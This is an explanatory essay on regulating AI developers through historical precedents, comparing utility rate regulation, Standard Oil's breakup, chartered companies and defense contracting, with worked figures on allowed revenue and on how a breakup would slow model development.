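If a second electric company ran its own wires down every street, the town would pay for twice as much wire and get no more electricity. Local electricity supply is therefore a *natural monopoly*, a business in which one firm can meet all the demand more cheaply than several could. *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (McNish, 2026) traces the idea to the late nineteenth century, when economists were trying to explain why railroads, telecommunications and electric power did not behave like other industries.

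In many American states, one company still has the sole right to sell electricity in its territory. Tech Policy Press' *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* describes how a state commission sets such a company's prices and approves its major investments, in proceedings where opponents can demand documents and give testimony. The company also has a *duty to serve*, which means it must supply everyone in its territory who pays the published price, treat similar customers alike, and get the commission's permission before it stops service. The East India Company's charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly without any such duty.

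Electric companies partly wanted this arrangement. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's largest electric company, urged his industry to accept state regulation because he thought competition was ruinous and expected a commission that fixed his prices to also keep competitors out. New York and Wisconsin gave commissions this power in 1907, 25 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York.

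Insull's reasons are worth remembering when the head of an AI company talks about utilities. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, who sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Altman probably meant that customers would pay for the amount they use, not that a commission should set prices. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) does call for regulation, arguing that AI models have a lot in common with electric infrastructure.

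### The rate formula

Commissions have traditionally set prices by working out how much money a company should take in each year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × capital invested

Depreciation is the share of the cost of plant and wires that the company recovers each year. The allowed return pays its lenders and shareholders. Suppose an electric company has invested $2 billion in equipment that lasts 25 years, spends $500 million a year on running it, pays $40 million a year in taxes, and may earn 7% on its investment. Its allowed revenue is $500 million for operating costs, $80 million for depreciation, $40 million for taxes and $140 million for the return, or $760 million in total. If it sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the average price is 15.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

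The company passes on its operating costs without adding a profit, so it can earn more only by investing more. If it builds another $500 million of plant, its allowed revenue rises by $55 million, and the price rises to 16.3 cents unless sales grow. Economists have worried since the 1960s that this encourages companies to overbuild. *Gridlocked* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, blames the same incentive for higher bills and says utilities asked for a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025.

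The formula gives strange results for a company whose main asset goes out of date quickly. The next table applies it to a hypothetical AI developer that also invests $2 billion, but in training a model that becomes worthless once a better one arrives.

| Millions of dollars a year | Electric company | Developer, new model every year | Developer, new model every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 500 | 500 | 500 |
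| Depreciation | 80 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Taxes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Return of 7% on $2 billion | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Allowed revenue | 760 | 2,680 | 4,680 |

The developer needs between three and a half and six times as much revenue as an electric company with the same capital, nearly all of it to replace its model. A commission could allow the higher figure, but no customer would have to pay it. A commission can promise an electric company 25 years of repayments because the customers have nowhere else to go, and if some do leave, it can let the company charge the others more. A developer that charged its remaining customers more would lose them to a competitor, or to a free open-weight model about half a year behind.

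A commission could solve this by keeping competitors out, as Insull wanted, but then customers would lose the choice they have now. The commission would also be slow, since states usually take most of a year to decide a rate case, and by then the developer might have replaced the model whose price was at issue.

The incentive to overbuild might be worse in AI than in electricity. A regulated company earns a return on capital, including computers, but not on operating costs, which include most of its researchers' salaries. A developer would therefore lower its own allowed profit by finding a way to train a model with half the computing power, and raise it by buying twice as many chips as it needed, provided the commission approved the purchase.

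### Which parts of AI could be a utility

Lawyers who favor utility regulation for AI put more weight on its other tools. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, also thinks natural monopoly is only one reason to use them. American utility law once covered grain elevators, slaughterhouses and even blacksmiths who shod horses. He says these businesses resembled one another in ways no checklist captures. They supplied something that many other activities needed, and competition among them often worked badly, for example because customers could not easily switch. By that reasoning, an AI developer might be a utility to a ministry that has rebuilt its work around one model, even though other customers can choose freely.

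McNish would regulate much less. He thinks an asset should count as a natural monopoly only if it meets five conditions: economies of scale that never run out, little difference between competing products, a clean separation from the rest of the business, a long record of apparent monopoly, and a compelling social purpose. His example is Google's web index, which covers about 45 billion pages. Microsoft's covers 7 billion and reportedly cost $4.5 billion. He thinks internet search as a whole does not qualify, because companies can compete by ranking and presenting results differently.

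AI models have large economies of scale because most of the cost comes before the first sale. But nearly all software has them, as McNish points out, and video game makers still compete. Models clearly fail his condition of a long record of dominance, since the lead has changed hands several times in 2026 alone. He also notes that AI products may have made his worries about search outdated during the year his article was in press.

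The main case for acting early comes from Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that AI technology changes quickly but the industry's structure does not, because chips, data and computing power will always be expensive. If governments wait until they understand the technology, the article argues, the leading companies will be too entrenched to regulate. It also predicted that only one or a few models would survive for many uses.

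For general-purpose models that prediction looks wrong so far. Several developers are still close to one another, and Sitaraman himself describes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* how DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources. The prediction has held up better for the businesses that supply the developers. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that open-weight models will not end the concentration, because people who use them still rent computers from the same few cloud companies.

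They would apply three main tools to those companies:

- *Separation* keeps a company out of its customers' business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favor their own coal over a competitor's. A similar rule would stop a cloud company from selling AI models.
- *Equal access* lets a company do both but makes it treat all customers alike, at published prices. It is harder to enforce, because customers who depend on the company may be afraid to complain.
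- *Interoperability* makes switching easier. Phone companies have to let people keep their numbers when they change provider, and a common interface could similarly let an app built on OpenAI's model run on Google's.

Open Markets Institute's *Competition policy, rigorously applied to AI, will ensure AI benefits the public* proposes taking cloud computing away from the biggest platforms and regulating it as a utility. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a paper that suggests a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from the securities business. The paper recommends this for the aftermath of an AI crash, when Congress might also turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud.

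McNish would probably disagree about the cloud, since he lists Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses among markets where a few large firms may compete well enough. He has a point about separation, which is a drastic remedy for a market with at least three large sellers. Equal access and interoperability rules would do much less harm if they turned out to be unnecessary. They also suit AI better than the rate formula does, because a rule against favoritism doesn't go out of date with each new model. A rule requiring a few months' notice before a company withdraws a service would have spared Windsurf its scramble in June 2025.

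### What utility law leaves out

Utility regulators mostly decide who gets a service and at what price. In *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen argues that they leave the company to choose its own inputs and design. An electricity commission could make sure that every home got cheap power, but limiting the pollution from power stations took separate environmental laws. Her main concern with AI is training data. Developers train models on data from platforms designed to capture attention and track behavior, and she thinks the models inherit the faults of that data. Giving everyone equal access to a model would not remove those faults.

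Her argument applies to dangerous abilities as well. A duty to serve everyone is a problem when the product can find flaws in a hospital's software. Utility law allows exceptions, so a commission could let developers turn away some customers. But the commission would decide which ones, and it might have ordered Anthropic to sell to the Pentagon during their dispute. Whether this is better than letting developers decide depends on how much one trusts the commission.

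Territory is also a problem, because a state commission regulates one state's customers, while most users of American AI live abroad. Bryson (2026) argues in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* that they are, and suggests that countries regulate them together by treaty. Members would share tax revenue in proportion to the customers, data and infrastructure in each region, and would penalize companies that broke the common rules. The shared revenue would give governments a reason to stay in the treaty, but the United States would have less reason to join because it already has most of the companies.

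In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter modeled on those of national banks. Officials would supervise the companies constantly, test models before release, and shut down any company that broke its charter's terms. The framework would also separate AI companies from the largest technology companies.

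Washington could then take away a company's permission to operate, as Elizabeth I could, but without having granted it a monopoly. The weak point is the term that bans models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could escape human control, because nobody has a test that could rule that out. A regulator would have to either refuse every model or approve some without being able to verify that they comply.

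### How Standard Oil got its share

John D. Rockefeller and his partners set up Standard Oil in Cleveland in 1870, with about 10% of American oil refining. By around 1880 it had about 90%. No government had granted it a monopoly, and anyone with some equipment could make its main product, kerosene for lamps.

Refiners had built far more capacity than they needed, and prices had collapsed. Early in 1872 Rockefeller joined the South Improvement Company, a scheme under which railroads would give its members a discount and also pay them a fee on every barrel their competitors shipped. Pennsylvania had chartered the company, but the legislature repealed the charter that spring after an outcry, before any oil had been shipped under the scheme. Meanwhile, Rockefeller had bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland in about six weeks, and many of them sold because they expected the scheme to ruin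 them.

Standard went on to get secret discounts from the railroads, buy refiners in other cities, and gain control of most of the pipelines. It was also efficient. The price of kerosene fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in 1885, so a regulator who looked only at what consumers paid would have seen nothing wrong.

### The path to dissolution

Ohio sued first, in 1890. In 1892 its supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust that ran the whole business, and Rockefeller's lawyers rearranged the shares. In 1899 they moved the business into a holding company in New Jersey, which had changed its laws to attract such firms.

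The Sherman Act of 1890 banned agreements that restrain trade and attempts to monopolize it, but the federal government did not use it against Standard until November 15, 1906. By then the journalist Ida Tarbell had published a long exposé of the company, and a federal bureau had documented its secret railroad rates. On May 15, 1911, after reviewing a record of about 12,000 pages, the Supreme Court upheld the order to break up the company. By the end of that year, Standard had become 34 companies.

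Standard Oil's share of refining had already fallen to about 64% by the time the court broke it up in 1911, 21 years after the Sherman Act and about 30 years after the company's peak. Large new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had allowed companies such as Gulf and Texaco to grow outside its control, and cars were starting to need gasoline, which Standard had treated as a by-product.

The breakup of Standard Oil did little for competition at first. Each shareholder received stock in all the successor companies, so the same people owned them, and most of the companies kept to their old regions. Rockefeller became much richer when the share prices rose. But the breakup did free the successors from headquarters. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, had found a way to get far more gasoline from each barrel of oil, but the head office had refused him about $1 million to put it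 into use. After the breakup the Indiana company funded it, and soon other refiners were buying licenses.

### What a breakup would do to AI developers

No AI developer has 90% of any market, and one that did might not have broken the law. American courts do not punish a monopoly that results from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident", in the words of a 1966 Supreme Court decision that McNish cites. Standard Oil lost because the judges thought it had excluded competitors on purpose. If one developer got far ahead because AI had sped up its research, prosecutors might find no misconduct.

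Suppose they won anyway. Standard's successors each got particular refineries and pipelines, whereas every successor of an AI developer could have a complete copy of its current model, because copying it costs almost nothing. Building the next model would be harder, because each computer and researcher could go to only one successor. If the developer's computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the world's additions of computing power have grown, a successor with a quarter of the computers would have what the whole company had eighteen months earlier. A split into 34 equal parts would set each one back by nearly four years.

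People who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome the slowdown, but foreign competitors would not slow down with the successor companies. A breakup would also increase the number of companies that have to protect a powerful model from theft. Still, Burton's story is a fair warning about what a single head office can miss, and AI has a similar example. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, which gave the industry a second leading developer without a court-ordered breakup.

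Most proposals to break up AI companies, including those from Jayapal and the campaigners for a separate cloud, would therefore separate layers of the business. Google has the most to lose because its business spans all the layers, while OpenAI and Anthropic would change much less.

The part of Rockefeller's career most relevant to AI is the six weeks when he bought his Cleveland competitors during a slump. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those in railroad history could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Companies have already found ways to absorb rivals without a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft paid the startup Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models, and hired most of its staff. Google did much the same with Windsurf in 2025, for $2.4 billion.

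Stopping such a deal is far easier than undoing it years later. Narechania and Sitaraman write that antitrust law is slow because it works after the harm, one company at a time, before judges who may know little about the technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that the technology companies' lawyers have hopelessly outmatched the government's. That may be a little too gloomy, since the government won its search case against Google, though the remedy was mild.

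### Antitrust law and the slowdown

Antitrust law could also stop AI developers from agreeing to be careful. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies' real aim is to keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

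AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit in which customers accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for subscriptions.

Rockefeller also said he was saving his industry from reckless competition, so suspicion of that argument has a long history. An honest agreement to slow down looks much like a cartel from outside, because in both cases the leading companies promise one another to produce less. But the companies need an antitrust exemption only if they make the agreement themselves. If Congress limited how fast or under what conditions anyone could train a model, developers could comply without colluding, and their customers would have no antitrust claim against them for doing so.

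### Contractors with one main customer

An American company that builds nuclear submarines can sell them at home only to the US government, and it needs the government's permission to sell weapons abroad. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, got 73% of its revenue from the US government in 2024. Lockheed has power because almost nobody else has its factories and skills, but the Pentagon also has power because it is almost the only buyer.

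Since no market sets a price for a new submarine, the Pentagon often pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. Congress banned fees that rise as a percentage of actual costs, because a contractor could then earn more by wasting money. The two sides usually agree on an estimate and set a fixed fee, legally limited to 10% of the estimate, or 15% for research and development. If the estimate for a new missile is $1 billion and the fee is $100 million, and the work ends up costing $1.4 billion, the Pentagon pays $1.5 billion. The overrun doesn't change the contractor's profit on that missile, but the record of high costs will support a higher estimate next time.

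The number of prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon on major weapons, fell from 51 in the 1990s to five in 2022, according to a Pentagon report from that year. The five were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The government had encouraged this consolidation. At a 1993 dinner that executives called the Last Supper, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, told the heads of the main contractors that spending would keep falling and that many of their companies would have to disappear. The Pentagon then helped pay for the mergers that followed. The government changed its mind only in 1998, when it sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

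The Pentagon then became more dependent on its contractors. For example, it did not buy all the technical data behind the F-35 fighter, so it relies on Lockheed Martin for much of the repair work. A ministry that builds its work around one developer's model risks a similar dependence.

Some remedies have worked reasonably fast. The Air Force was unhappy with Pratt & Whitney's F-16 engine, and in 1979 it began paying General Electric to develop another. Five years later it split its order and gave General Electric three-quarters. Pratt & Whitney improved its terms once it had a competitor. Marcuzzi and Terzi recommend essentially the same remedy for SpaceX.

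### Is the government a big enough customer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the leading AI developers would come to work with the government roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The Pentagon took a similar position in its dispute with Anthropic, assuming that a military buyer decides how to use what it has bought.

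AI developers' revenue is the main reason to doubt this.

| Company | Share of revenue from government |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, 2024 | 73%, from the US government |
| Palantir, 2024 | 55%, from all governments |
| OpenAI, 2025 | At most about 1.5%, from the Pentagon |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | At most about 1.4%, from the Pentagon |

The last two rows treat the full $200 million of each agreement as if the Pentagon paid it within a year, which it probably did not. They compare that sum with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion and with Anthropic's annualized sales of roughly $14 billion as of February 2026. The rows leave out sales through other contractors, but civilian agencies added very little while they were paying $1 for the models.

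Lockheed Martin could not survive a ban like the one the Pentagon imposed on Anthropic, which went public nine months later. The Pentagon provided 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue, so it couldn't control the company by threatening to leave. That may be why Hegseth invoked the supply chain law and tried to scare off Anthropic's other customers.

The comparison with defense contractors would fit better if developers made models too dangerous for public sale, leaving the government as the main lawful customer. Mythos was a small step in that direction, but both private companies and government agencies used it. A developer might also want cost-based contracts for work that no commercial customer would pay for, such as a model that runs only on classified computers.

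Aschenbrenner expected the government to bring developers and cloud companies together in a joint venture, which also has an American precedent. According to CSIS, after the First World War the Navy and the Justice Department made General Electric, Westinghouse and Marconi pool their radio patents, which led to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). In 1930 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the same group, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA. A government that combines AI developers for security may likewise split them up a decade later.

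The Pentagon has also begun to take stakes in its suppliers. It is the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's only rare earth mine, and CSIS puts its stake at 15%. That makes sense for a mine with few other backers. A developer that can raise tens of billions from the public needs the Pentagon's money much less, so it has less reason to accept the Pentagon's conditions.

### Four precedents side by side

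| | Chartered company | Public utility | Standard Oil | Defense contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | A charter, then an army and taxes | A network that is cheapest with one owner | Secret railroad rates and purchases of competitors | Factories and skills that few others have |
| Relation to the state | Its partner, its lender and a ruler abroad | Holder of a local monopoly at regulated prices | A private firm with no special grant | Supplier to one main buyer |
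| Remedy | Takeover in steps | A price commission and a duty to serve | A split into 34 companies | Audits, blocked mergers and second suppliers |
| Time the remedy took | 101 years, from 1773 to 1874 | 25 years, from 1882 to 1907 | 21 years, from 1890 to 1911 | 5 years for the F-16 engine, from 1979 to 1984 |
| Question it answers best | What happens when a state lets a company govern? | How can a government protect customers who cannot leave? | How can it stop one company from buying up the others? | How can it rely on a supplier without being at its mercy? |

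The four periods start from different kinds of events, so only their rough order means much. The quickest remedy needed only government money for a second supplier, not a new law or a court. The Air Force's engine is probably the most useful precedent in the table for a government that worries about depending on one AI developer. For ordinary customers, the duty to serve is more useful, because a small business cannot pay for a second supplier.

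Utility law applies to frontier AI developers in modified form, as rules on fair access and notice. Standard Oil is a misleading precedent as long as no developer has bought up its competitors, as are the defense contractors while the government remains a minor customer.
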